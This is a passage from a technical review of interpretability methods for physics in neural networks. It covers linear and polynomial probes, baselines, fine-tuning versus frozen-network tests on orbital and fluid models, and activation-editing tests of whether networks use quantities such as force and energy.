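**Raw inputs.** Video generators start from noise and clean it up in steps. At each step, *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* compared a linear probe on the network's hidden state with a similar probe on the noisy video the network received. At the highest noise level, the input probe could only guess. As the video became cleaner, the hidden-state probe's advantage shrank for some quantities, but for gravity and launch angle it was still 0.40 to 0.69 in every model at the cleanest input measured.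 For the angle at which objects approach each other, the advantage was 0.47 in one model and 0.30 in another, while a third model did not recover the angle at all (−0.05). An advantage like the one for gravity shows that the network has rearranged the video to make the quantity easier to read, which a layer that copies its input does not do.

When the input is much larger than the hidden state, it is fairer to compress the input to the same size before comparing probes on the two. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) study a network that compresses a driving manoeuvre into ten numbers. They also reduce the recorded manoeuvres to ten numbers with principal component analysis, a standard linear compression, and fit the same probes to both sets.

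**The untrained baseline.** *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studied a network that builds candidate drug molecules. Linear probes predicted a drug-likeness score with an R² of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained copy. Across all the properties, the untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one, and it did slightly better on molecular size and weight. The molecular graph that both networks received evidently gave the probes enough information. The baseline matters even more with flexible probes. *RigidBench* (2026) probed a video generator for the physical state of moving objects and found that using a small neural network as the probe narrowed the gap between the trained models and a randomly initialised one. A small gap means that training added little to what a probe can read, but the trained network may still use the quantity, even if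 random weights also pass it on.

**Shuffled labels.** Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed a language model for parts of speech, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Only a probe that memorises words can predict these random tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task mean little. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepted the need for a baseline but objected that a fixed random tag per word makes the control an unrealistically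 simple lookup task, since a real word like "love" can be either a noun or a verb.

The control does not carry over directly to physics. It works on language because the words in the test set also occur in the training set. Continuous physical states rarely repeat, so if a researcher shuffles energies between trajectories and tests on new ones, every probe scores about 0, however much it can memorise. To measure memorisation, the researcher has to give each trajectory a random energy and test on other frames of the same trajectories. That split would be a mistake for the real labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. The copying layer shows that this inference is too strong in physics.

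A probe can pass the shuffled-label control and still read the wrong quantity. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) probed a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, aiming to read out the fraction of the task still to be done. Probes with true labels beat probes with shuffled labels by a wide margin, even when the probes were large, and a linear probe at the first layer reached an R² of 0.95. The researchers then changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on a plate to putting an apple there, while the robot was still handling the pear. The probe's output hardly changed, so it had probably tracked the images alone, regardless of the instructed task.

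**Probe size.** Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting their probes. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and early stopping did not reliably help. For a physical quantity, the most useful result of a sweep over probe sizes is the size at which the score stops rising, compared with where it stops rising for probes on the raw inputs. If both curves jump from 0 to 1 between the linear and the quadratic probe, as they do for the copying layer, the squaring probably happens in the probe.

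**Description length.** Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits the first small block of labels without any model, fits a probe to it, uses that probe to compress the next block, refits on everything sent so far, and continues. For labels with K possible values, the total is

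t₁·log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe fitted on blocks 1 to i assigns to the next labels. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. At the lowest layer of a language model, Hewitt and Liang's random tags were easier to predict than the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but they needed 302 kilobits instead of 173.

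For a continuous quantity with bell-shaped errors, a probe with a given R² saves ½·log₂(1/(1 − R²)) bits per measurement compared with always guessing the mean. The linear energy probe, with an R² of 0.94, saves 2 bits. Few physics papers compute code lengths, but some report the learning curves needed to calculate them. *PhyLatent* (2026) compared two networks that predict the results of a robot's actions. With every label available, probes scored 0.874 on one and 0.744 on the other. With 1% of the labels, the gap was much larger, at 0.610 and 0.268. The better network was trained with related physical quantities as targets, so the paper does not treat its score as independent confirmation.

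Testing a probe on regimes absent from its fit is a good way to catch linear probes that work only because of the range they were fitted on. The linear energy probe fitted on the range 0 to 1 predicts (x + v)/2 − 1/6. At x = v = −1 the true energy is 1, but the probe outputs −1.17. Over the whole range from −1 to 1, its mean squared error is about ten times the variance of the energy, which gives an R² of −9.4. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) is mainly about the damage done by retraining a network before probing it, but it also tests linear probes on simulation settings absent from the fit.

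Kutluozen and colleagues ran a similar test with two drawing styles. When probes fitted in one style were applied to the other, their correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, compared with a fall from 0.51 to 0.23 for probes on the untrained network. The transferred probes were also badly calibrated, which correlation does not measure. Their raw R² went as low as −58.8 because the two styles produce features on different scales. After the team rescaled the output on half of the new data, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

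### What a linear probe can miss

Linear probes can miss information that is present, as the first ones on the Othello network did. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar case in language models, where a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed the same problem by passing the state of a pole balanced on a cart through a fixed nonlinear function, which was invertible and so lost no information. A nonlinear probe recovered the state with an R² of 1, but a linear probe did poorly.

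The choice of probe can reverse a comparison between networks. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compared its own network with an earlier one on a task in which a robot pushes a block. Linear probes recovered the block's angle better from the earlier network, but nonlinear probes recovered it much better from the new one.

It is often unclear whether a probe reads a quantity or computes it. Mammen and colleagues found that linear probes on their network's ten-number hidden state recovered a car's starting and final speeds with an R² of at least 0.94. For the durations of the three phases of a manoeuvre, linear probes scored only 0.07 to 0.11 and nonlinear probes 0.46 to 0.66. They conclude that the network encodes the timing of events nonlinearly. But the hidden state has to contain enough information to reconstruct the whole manoeuvre, so anything computable from the manoeuvre, including its phase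 durations, is also computable from the hidden state. When they replaced the hidden state with random vectors, the probes scored around 0. This rules out overfitting, but the nonlinear probes could still be computing the durations themselves.

### Polynomial probes

If some nonlinearity is necessary, a small neural network is a rather arbitrary choice. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) derive the options from a symmetry. Suppose two networks give identical outputs, and each computes them as weighted sums of its final hidden state. Under mild conditions, the two hidden states h and h′ are related by h′ = Ah + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a constant shift. The networks' behaviour doesn't favour either set of coordinates, so a type of probe that works in one should have an exact equivalent in the other.

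Many plausible types of probe fail this requirement. For example, a probe that can square individual activations but not multiply different ones cannot express h₁h₂. If a change of coordinates makes h₁ + h₂ a single activation, the same type of probe can square it, and that square contains h₁h₂. Lee and Kondor prove that the only families of probes that meet the requirement with a fixed, finite number of adjustable weights are the sets of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and quadratic probes, with every square and every pairwise product, are degree 2. To test the theorem, they converted a full quadratic probe to new coordinates without refitting, and its scores stayed almost exactly the same, while the R² of a probe limited to 50 chosen terms fell to −18.3.

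Full quadratic probes are large. With n activations they have (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 weights, which is 2,145 for 64 activations and 296,065 for 768. Lee and Kondor therefore use a few products of weighted sums plus a linear part:

f(h) = Σᵣ αᵣ(aᵣ·h + bᵣ)(cᵣ·h + dᵣ) + linear terms.

The spring's energy needs two such products, x·x and v·v. In language models, they tested probes for whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on a product of two features. They first fitted linear probes for simple grammatical features, then combined the probes' outputs. The score was the probability of ranking a matching pair above a mismatched one, where 0.5 is chance. Across three model sizes, a linear combination scored 0.73 to 0.76, a full quadratic one 0.82 to 0.87, and a single product 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic probe did worse than the single product because it overfitted.

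The symmetry argument is exact only for the last layer, as Lee and Kondor point out, and deeper layers may have different symmetries. It also doesn't stop a probe from computing the quantity, since a degree-2 probe can express the formula for energy. But it gives a better scale for the sweep, because the lowest degree that works shows how many multiplications separate the stored numbers from the target.

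### Cyclones that larger probes could not separate

A larger probe can help only if the hidden state still distinguishes the cases. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, tested this on tropical cyclones with TC-Bench, a dataset that pairs infrared satellite images from 1980 to 2024 with measurements of each storm. They probed general-purpose image models for the pressure at each storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The team kept whole storms out of each fit and balanced the data between moderate storms and intense ones (below 980 hectopascals). They divided errors by the spread of the pressures, so an error of 1 corresponds to guessing the mean.

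Linear probes did clearly worse on intense storms in every model. To check whether the probes were too simple, the team fitted two nonlinear ones to DINOv3, the best model under linear probing:

| Probe or model | Error, moderate storms | Error, intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network on DINOv3 | 0.382 | 0.473 |
| Small transformer on DINOv3 | 0.284 | 0.503 |
| Linear probe on the video model V-JEPA 2 | 0.235 | 0.334 |

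The transformer, a more flexible network, did better than the two-layer probe on moderate storms but no better on intense ones, so the gap between moderate and intense storms widened. In intense storms, the hidden states varied along about 60% fewer independent directions than in moderate ones, and storms with different pressures had similar hidden states, which may explain the lack of improvement. If two storms of 905 and 915 hectopascals produce nearly the same hidden state, no probe can tell them apart.

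The images contain some of the missing information. An ordinary image network trained from scratch to predict pressure had a mean error of 0.4 on intense storms. The team scaled that error by the spread of the network's own test set, so it is only roughly comparable with the errors in the table. A linear probe on the video model did better than both nonlinear probes on DINOv3. The video model still had a gap between moderate and intense storms, which may be partly because strong storms look more alike.

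### Choosing a probe size and reporting the result

No single probe size is right for every network, so the choice has to come out of a comparison that the researcher plans in advance:

1. Keep whole trajectories for testing, and set aside a range of physical conditions that no probe sees during fitting.
2. Fit a linear probe, a quadratic probe made of a few products, and one or two small neural networks. Tune the weight penalty separately for each probe and each network, including the untrained one.
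3. Fit the same probes to the raw inputs and to several untrained copies of the network.
4. Pick the smallest probe whose validation score is close to the best, for example within 0.02. If it scores about as well on the raw inputs, the result only shows that the layer preserves the information from which the quantity can be computed.
5. If a nonlinear probe wins, decode the state variables separately and put them into the known formula. For the spring, that means computing (x̂² + v̂²)/2 from the decoded position x̂ and velocity v̂. If this matches the nonlinear probe, the probe has found nothing beyond position and velocity.
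6. Test the chosen probe on the conditions set aside in step 1 and, if memorisation is possible, on random labels per trajectory.

The report should give the scores of every probe and baseline tried, with their spread across random seeds. It should also give separate scores for each quantity. In *PhyLatent*, almost the whole advantage came from the position and orientation of the robot's gripper, where R² rose from 0.654 to 0.982. For the object the robot was handling, R² rose only from 0.779 to 0.789.

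## Testing the frozen network or a retrained one

A sweep over probe sizes can extend past small neural networks to fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a large pretrained model to a new task. A researcher adds a new output layer to the network under study and trains every weight, old and new, on a few labelled examples of the quantity. This is the most powerful probe available because it includes the whole network.

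Fitting a probe leaves the hidden state unchanged, but fine-tuning changes it. Suppose a hidden unit outputs h = w·x with w = 1, and the new task is to predict 2x. A probe v·h solves this with v = 2. Fine-tuning instead starts v at a random value, say −0.5, and adjusts v and w together. After many small steps, training settles near w = 1.55 and v = 1.29. The weight w has grown by more than half, although the task didn't require changing it. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a fine-tuned network's answers come from what it learned before fine-tuning or during it.

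### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test whether a network trained on planetary motion had learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and sorted every coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new systems, its R² was above 0.9999. A hundred steps into a rollout, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had stayed where it was.

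The team had two reasons for not relying on ordinary probes. Several descriptions of a system may be readable from the same hidden state, and a probe doesn't show which of them the network uses. A probe's score also depends on how the researcher codes the state, as the two ways of labelling Othello squares had shown.

Their alternative, the inductive bias probe, starts from the "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over all possible functions, no learning method extrapolates from a few examples better than any other. Each method does well on only some functions, and the functions it tends towards are its inductive bias. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics and is then trained on a few labels that depend on a planet's state, its predictions for new cases should also depend on the state.

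In the Othello version of the test, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled games, and recorded which labels it gave to new games. They repeated this with 100 random labellings. Two orders of play that lead to the same board should receive the same label, and different boards should often receive different labels. Unseen boards have no correct label, so the test measures consistency rather than accuracy.

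For orbits, the state consisted of six numbers: relative position, relative velocity and the two masses. Each of the 100 fine-tuning sets contained 100 points labelled with a weighted sum of the six. Vafa and colleagues compared the results with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

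They then fine-tuned the network to predict force vectors for the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true vector at 1% of the points on each orbit. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. A nearest-neighbour model given the true state predicted those vectors well from the same labels, so the labels held enough information.

In a larger test, the team fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 systems whose stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's mass. They made the task fairly easy by adding two labelled points from every test system and testing only on states close to those in training. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, on five random samples of the predictions. The true law is m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's and r the distance. The search returned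 a different formula each time, including cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three of the five did not contain the distance. When run on the oracle's predictions, it returned the correct law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. When they fine-tuned their Othello networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that such rules arise when a network keeps enough information to predict the next step but not the full state.

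### A reply that leaves the network frozen

Christian Internò, Jumpei Yamaguchi and colleagues replied in February 2026 with *The Observer Effect in World Models*, arguing that fine-tuning overwrites the knowledge it is meant to measure. Their method, PhyIP, freezes the network and fits one linear map from its hidden state to the value of a quantity at the next time step. The same map has to work at every time step, and the team tests it in physical conditions that pretraining did not cover. Symbolic regression then fits a formula to the map's outputs.

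The team also derived a bound on the error of such a probe. It covers networks that predict by adding an update to the current state, and it concerns the change in a quantity over one time step:

probe error ≤ C₁·ε + C₂·K²·Var(x) + a small term for the length of the step.

Here ε is the network's prediction error, K measures how sharply the quantity curves as a function of the state, and Var(x) is the variance of the states. The derivation assumes that over a short step, the quantity changes by roughly its slope times the change in state. It also assumes that when the update is small, the part of the network that turns the hidden state into that change is roughly linear. Multiplying the slope by this linear map gives a linear probe. The probe uses one average slope for all states, so its error grows if the slope varies a lot between them.

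The bound implies that if a quantity is nearly linear in the state, a probe can read its changes from any network that predicts well, whatever method the network uses. The bound guarantees little for gravity. Gravitational strength, 1/r², rises fastest toward the star, which is to the left for a planet on the right of its orbit and to the right for one on the left. These slopes cancel over orbits in every orientation, so the probe in the derivation would predict no change. The orbital transformer also chooses among bins instead of adding an update, so the evidence for force in its hidden state must come from the measurements.

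Those came from 50 test sets outside the pretraining conditions, on which the team compared six ways of recovering the force vector:

| Method | Mean error | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw inputs | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 12.1% | 0.96 |
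| Retraining the last layer only | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The gap between 0.91 and 0.05 is a serious problem for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion. If one fixed linear map can read the force under unfamiliar conditions, the failure of fine-tuning does not show that the hidden state lacked the force. The team also warns against nonlinear probes, but on orbits the nonlinear probe's error was slightly lower than the linear probe's.

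The score of 0.91 has weaknesses too. The team chose which layer to probe, the input to the network's tenth block, by comparing results on the same 50 test sets, which favours the frozen probes. The comparison also lacks an untrained network. A linear probe on the raw inputs fails because it cannot compute 1/r², and random nonlinear features could help it do so. Internò and David Klindt, another member of the team, know this problem well from co-authoring the work by Kutluozen and colleagues on linear probes that succeed on random networks.

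The probe's formula is even weaker evidence. *The Observer Effect in World Models* reports recovering the inverse-square law, but only one of its three listed formulas contains 1/r². That formula is 0.1/r² plus a sine term, which the team treats as noise. The simplest of the three, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance. Symbolic regression returns whichever short formula fits best, and several poor formulas can fit noisy readings about equally well.

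### What fine-tuning did to the orbital network

To see why fine-tuning failed, the team compared the network before and after. Weights changed by less than 2% in the early blocks and by about 10% in the deeper ones. A standard measure of similarity between hidden states stayed near 1 in the early layers and fell below 0.2 in the altered ones. Among the units whose weights changed most, the best correlation with speed and with distance dropped by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass held steady.

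The team calls this erasure, but a drop of 0.15 in the best single unit is modest, and other units may have taken over the information. In a replication on our solar system, the fine-tuned network's force for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force. The sign was wrong, but the correlation would have been near zero if the network had lost the force entirely.

The training data provide a simpler explanation. In the fine-tuning set that the team rebuilt, the star's mass, m₂, was always 1.0, whereas pretraining had covered a wide range of masses. The formulas m₁m₂/r² and m₁/r² therefore give identical labels. The labels also contained little information about distance, because Vafa and colleagues had rescaled the force vectors on each orbit so that the largest had length one. This removes the difference in strength between Mercury and Neptune and leaves only the variation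 within each orbit, which is about 6% for Earth.

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give an extreme example of such an ambiguity. In suitable units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves identically under an inverse-square pull and under a pull that grows in proportion to distance, so even a perfect, endless recording of the orbit can't distinguish the two laws. Releasing the planet from rest at radius 2 would distinguish them, because the pull there is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the linear one.

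Narrow data cannot fully explain these errors. Any attractive force directed at the star gives the same force vectors on a circular orbit, yet the fine-tuned network got them wrong. The strange force laws came from the 9,000 systems with varied star masses, not from the solar-system set. *The Observer Effect in World Models* nevertheless presents one of those laws, alongside its own formula, as an example of the damage done by narrow fine-tuning.

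The frozen and fine-tuned networks also differ in more than method. The team fitted its probes to examples drawn from the pretraining conditions but fine-tuned on the narrow set. It lists a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate that worked best for Vafa and colleagues, and larger steps disturb a network more. Fitting the probe and fine-tuning the network on the same labels, at several learning rates, would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

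### Energy in simulated gases

The second half of the reply's evidence comes from fluid simulations of gas in and around stars, where the case against fine-tuning rests mainly on a network that had learned badly. All the networks trained on exploding stars predicted the next state poorly, and a linear probe for the gas's internal energy missed by about 140% on average. After full fine-tuning, the error fell to 18% (with a spread as large as the error) and the correlation with the true energy reached 0.71. The original network had not learned to predict the explosion, so fine-tuning must have supplied most of the final accuracy. It could do so because the network's inputs include the gas's pressure, density and temperature, which largely determine its internal energy.

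Fine-tuning did little harm on the other two simulations. For a turbulent layer of cooling gas, the frozen linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the true energy, compared with 0.81 for the fine-tuned network. For the outer layers of a red supergiant star, the errors were 18% for the probe and 21% for the fine-tuned network. The drop to 0.05 was therefore found for only one network, one quantity and one fine-tuning set.

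In the turbulent layer, PhyIP recovered the law energy ≈ 1.48 × pressure, which is close to the correct constant of 1.5. But pressure is one of the four fields the network receives at every point, so the hidden state only has to pass its input along for a linear probe to find this law. The law involves no multiplication of fields and no curvature.

The raw-input control should have exposed this, but it scored only 0.32, probably because of how the team built it. The probe on the network used the same few weights at every grid point and summed the results, which is exactly the form of the true law. The control instead learned a separate weight for each of the 65,536 input numbers. With shared weights, it could have computed the current energy exactly by putting 1.5 on pressure and 0 on everything else.

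In the red supergiant, symbolic regression gave 1.45 × pressure plus 0.42 × density × (radial speed)². The team interprets the second term as a correction for kinetic energy, citing its correct units as support. But internal energy excludes the energy of bulk motion, so the term is more likely a proxy for something that rises and falls with the gas's speed.

### Choosing the test to fit the question

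Othello networks have done well on tests of the frozen network but poorly on one test after retraining. Probes on frozen networks read the board almost perfectly, and edits to the encoded board changed the predicted moves as the rules require. But Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their own Othello transformer on random labels, and it was no more consistent than an untrained one at giving the same label to games with the same board (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect). Pretraining had still taught it something useful about the board. When fine-tuned to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for a network trained from scratch.

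Fine-tuning directly measures how a pretrained model will extrapolate after it is adapted with a handful of labels. This is the relevant test for someone who plans to adapt the model, because even if force is readable from the hidden state, the adapted model will predict forces badly if fine-tuning doesn't build on it. Finding out what pretraining put into the network requires testing the frozen state and comparing it with an untrained copy and a matching probe on the inputs. Fine-tuning can show this only if the same procedure does clearly worse on a randomly initialised network.

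Other groups have since worked on the force test. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several pretrained networks, each with the same 25 force labels per orbit and 1,000 updates to all its weights. They scored the networks by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force arrows, which is 1 when the directions match. Networks pretrained only to predict the next position averaged 0.337 over 16 cases. A network that used coordinates relative to the star, and had also learned to predict how its own hidden state changes as a planet moves, scored 0.544. When the star's mass was doubled, without refitting, the scores fell to 0.271 and 0.413.

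Some differences between pretrained networks therefore survive fine-tuning, so testing a fine-tuned network gives some information about the network before fine-tuning. The network that did best on the force test was not the most accurate forecaster in the study, which was a network with a module for the geometry between bodies. The winning network's force results come from a single pretraining run, and Christou and colleagues report mixed results from repeating the force test over five runs for two of the other networks.

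Neither side of the dispute has shown that the orbital network uses force to predict orbits. *The Observer Effect in World Models* describes no edits to hidden states, so its positive result shows only that force is decodable. A transformer that sees a long history of positions can continue the curve without computing any force, a possibility that *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explores. In every system they tested, including the pendulum, Liao and Cao found quantities that were decodable but unused. If the orbital network does use force, doubling the force encoded in its hidden state should double how far the predicted path bends away from a straight line.

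## Replacing a quantity inside the network and measuring the effect

To double the force encoded in a hidden state, a researcher needs a rule for changing the activations and a figure for how far the predicted path should then bend. Three rules are in common use. All of them take a direction u of length one, usually from a probe, and add some multiple of it to the hidden state h:

- Removal: h_edited = h − (u·h)u
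- Steering: h_edited = h + αu
- Interchange: h_edited = h + (u·h′ − u·h)u

α is a number the researcher picks, and h′ is the hidden state from the donor run. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) covers all three in one mathematical framework, but they are used to answer different questions.

### What each edit can show

Researchers remove a quantity to test whether a network needs it, but it is unclear what removing a physical variable means. Suppose a probe reads a pendulum's angular velocity as 2(u·h) + 0.3. Deleting the component of h along u makes the reading 0.3 for every pendulum, so the deletion replaces the velocity with a fixed value that is wrong in almost every state. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats deletions as edits of a particular size, which depends on whether the researcher sets the component to zero or to its average.

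Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removing and replacing information in the language model BERT about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They edited the hidden state and checked the result with separately trained probes. Switching between singular and plural scored 1.00 for completeness, meaning that the checking probes' output fully matched the new value. Removing the information with the same kind of linear classifiers scored 0.33. Canby and colleagues suggest that the checking probes could not properly evaluate the removals because every English subject is either singular or plural.

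Removal and interchange can also give different results when both work as intended. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives an example in which several components add up to a score whose sign determines the decision. The score starts at −1. Replacing any one component with its donor value adds 1.5 and flips the decision, while deleting any one adds only 0.5 and does not. No single component is therefore necessary for the original decision, even though replacing any one is enough to change it.

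Steering lets a researcher vary the size of a change but doesn't show what size is correct. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) steered two networks that simulate Atari games, using directions from probes for the positions of the ball and paddle. In one network, the change in the predicted next frame grew with the steering strength |α|, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position. Zhang concludes that the network uses these quantities. The test is too weak to support this conclusion, because pushing harder in almost any direction will change a network's output more. Using |α| also discards the sign of α, so the result doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved left when it should have.

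Steering can use real hidden states to set the size of its change, as an interchange does. One test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales the steering vector to match the length of the hidden-state change caused by a real change of prompt. Much larger vectors may produce hidden states unlike any that occur on real inputs.

### Which direction to push along

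The direction that best reads out a quantity is often the wrong direction to edit along. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ = x + v and h₂ = x, where x is position and v is velocity. A probe reads the velocity perfectly as h₁ − h₂. To raise the reading by 1 along the probe's own direction, an edit adds 0.5 to h₁ and subtracts 0.5 from h₂. Because h₂ is the position, this also lowers the position by 0.5. After a time step of 0.01, the predicted position should be 0.01 higher than it would be without the edit, but it is 0.49 lower.

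The correct edit adds 1 to h₁ and leaves h₂ alone. A researcher can find it by running the regression backwards, predicting each activation from the quantity:

pᵢ = cov(hᵢ, v) / var(v).

If x and v vary independently, this formula gives 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) gives the same formula for directions that represent concepts in a network. The values change if x and v are correlated in the data. With equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1.5 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂, so the edit moves the position again.

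Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how often the two directions differ. For truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, they built a range of directions, from one adjusted to separate the two classes of text as cleanly as possible to the plain difference between the class averages, which is the backwards regression for a yes-or-no label. They compared steering effects at a fixed amount of disturbance to unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was. The exact best direction for steering was less stable and depended on the layer and the texts.

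In an interchange, the probe can supply the amount and the backwards regression the direction:

h_edited = h + p·(v̂(h′) − v̂(h)),

where v̂ is the probe's reading and p is scaled so that the reading lands on the donor's value.

### The right change, by the right amount

The test for causal use replaces a quantity inside the network and compares the resulting change in the network's prediction with the change in the output of a simulator restarted from the altered state. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a similar test for their robot model, scoring an edit by how well the edited model's output matches the unedited model's output on the altered input.

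Over many pairs of states, the researcher needs both the correlation between the network's change and the physical change, and the slope of the first against the second, because correlation ignores scale. If every edit to the angular velocity moves the next angle by a tenth of the correct amount, the correlation is 1 but the slope is 0.1.

| Correlation | Slope | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The network uses the quantity, within the range tested |
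| Near 1 | Well below 1 | The network uses it, but the edit changed only part of what it relies on |
| Near 0, large changes in output | Any | The edit disturbs the prediction without controlling the quantity |
| Near 0, tiny changes in output | Near 0 | The network doesn't use it here, or the edit missed the copy it uses |

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran a demanding version of this test on velocity. They simulated two discs colliding in a box and trained a network that carries a hidden state of 192 numbers from one time step to the next. The training data included trajectories in which one disc's velocity had suddenly changed. They first gave the network altered observations through its ordinary input, and its predictions of the altered futures were accurate enough to pass in at least 92% of cases.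 Without this check, a failed edit inside the network could mean only that the network cannot predict such futures.

They then recorded how the hidden state changed for 1,024 of these alterations and extracted the few directions that accounted for most of the change. A linear map computed how much to add along each direction from the discs' true state and the requested velocity change. Liu and Chen added the resulting vector to the hidden state once, let the network run for 12 steps with no further input, and compared the rollout with the simulator's.

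Editing one or two directions was not enough, but editing four was. Three were not tested. One or two may have failed because two discs with two velocity components each have four velocities to edit. Of three newly trained networks, two passed the full test, and the third passed only on trajectories with collisions. Random edits of the same size failed in all three. Editing the same four directions also worked for changing both velocity components of one disc at once, in about 90% of cases.

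This is good evidence that the network uses velocity. It doesn't show that velocity is easy to locate from the activations alone, because the linear map receives the discs' true state. A similar edit to position failed the controls that tested whether the effect was specific to the intended change.

### Overwriting a conserved quantity

Liao and Cao applied an interchange to conserved quantities. They trained small networks, each with fewer than 100,000 weights, to predict the next state of several physical systems, and then froze them. The test has five steps:

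1. Fit a linear probe for the invariant φ at the layer where it is easiest to read, and take the probe's direction u.
2. Draw a random pair of states, a target s and a donor s′.
3. Overwrite the target's component along u with the donor's.
4. Run the rest of the network for one prediction step, and record the change Δg in a chosen readout of the output.
5. Over many pairs, correlate Δg with the difference in the invariant, Δφ = φ(s′) − φ(s).

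They call this correlation τ:

τ = cov(Δφ, Δg) / √(var(Δφ)·var(Δg)).

| System | Invariant | R² of probe | τ, next-state prediction | τ, output trained on the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Particle pulled towards a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Circuit with a coil and a capacitor | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Wave on 32 points | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
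| Poseidon-B, fluid flow | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

Poseidon-B is a pretrained foundation model with 158 million weights that predicts fluid flow and similar systems. Liao and Cao tested it on 512 flows without retraining. Its hidden state unsurprisingly contains kinetic energy, since the model receives the velocity field and Modgil could read energy even from an untrained fluid network. Recurrent networks and transformers trained on the pendulum gave the same next-state result as the plain network, with a τ of +0.02.

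Liao and Cao conclude that next-state predictors store these quantities without using them. The pendulum theory makes this likely, since angle and velocity already determine the next state, but τ may be unable to show it.

Suppose a network stores a pendulum's energy E and computes the pendulum's velocity from it. At the bottom of the swing, the velocity is ±√(2E), so replacing an energy of 0.5 with a donor's value of 1.125 should change the velocity from 1 to 1.5 if the pendulum is moving right, and from −1 to −1.5 if it is moving left. The same energy increase of 0.625 therefore changes the velocity by +0.5 in one case and −0.5 in the other. Over swings in both directions, these changes cancel, so τ is 0 even though the network uses energy exactly as physics requires.

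Whether this happened depends on the readout, which Liao and Cao describe as the network's prediction along the output coordinate that is sensitive to the invariant. If that is a fixed coordinate such as the next angular velocity, a τ of 0 carries little information. The same cancellation affects the energy of a wave and angular momentum. A larger L means a larger v_y on one side of the orbit and a smaller one on the other. A slope fitted to the same numbers would cancel too. Comparing each prediction with the simulator's next state, computing the energy of the predicted state, or reporting the average absolute change in output would avoid the problem. Liao and Cao also describe the network's output as essentially unchanged. If they measured this directly, it would be much stronger evidence than τ.

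### Invariants that are linear in the outputs

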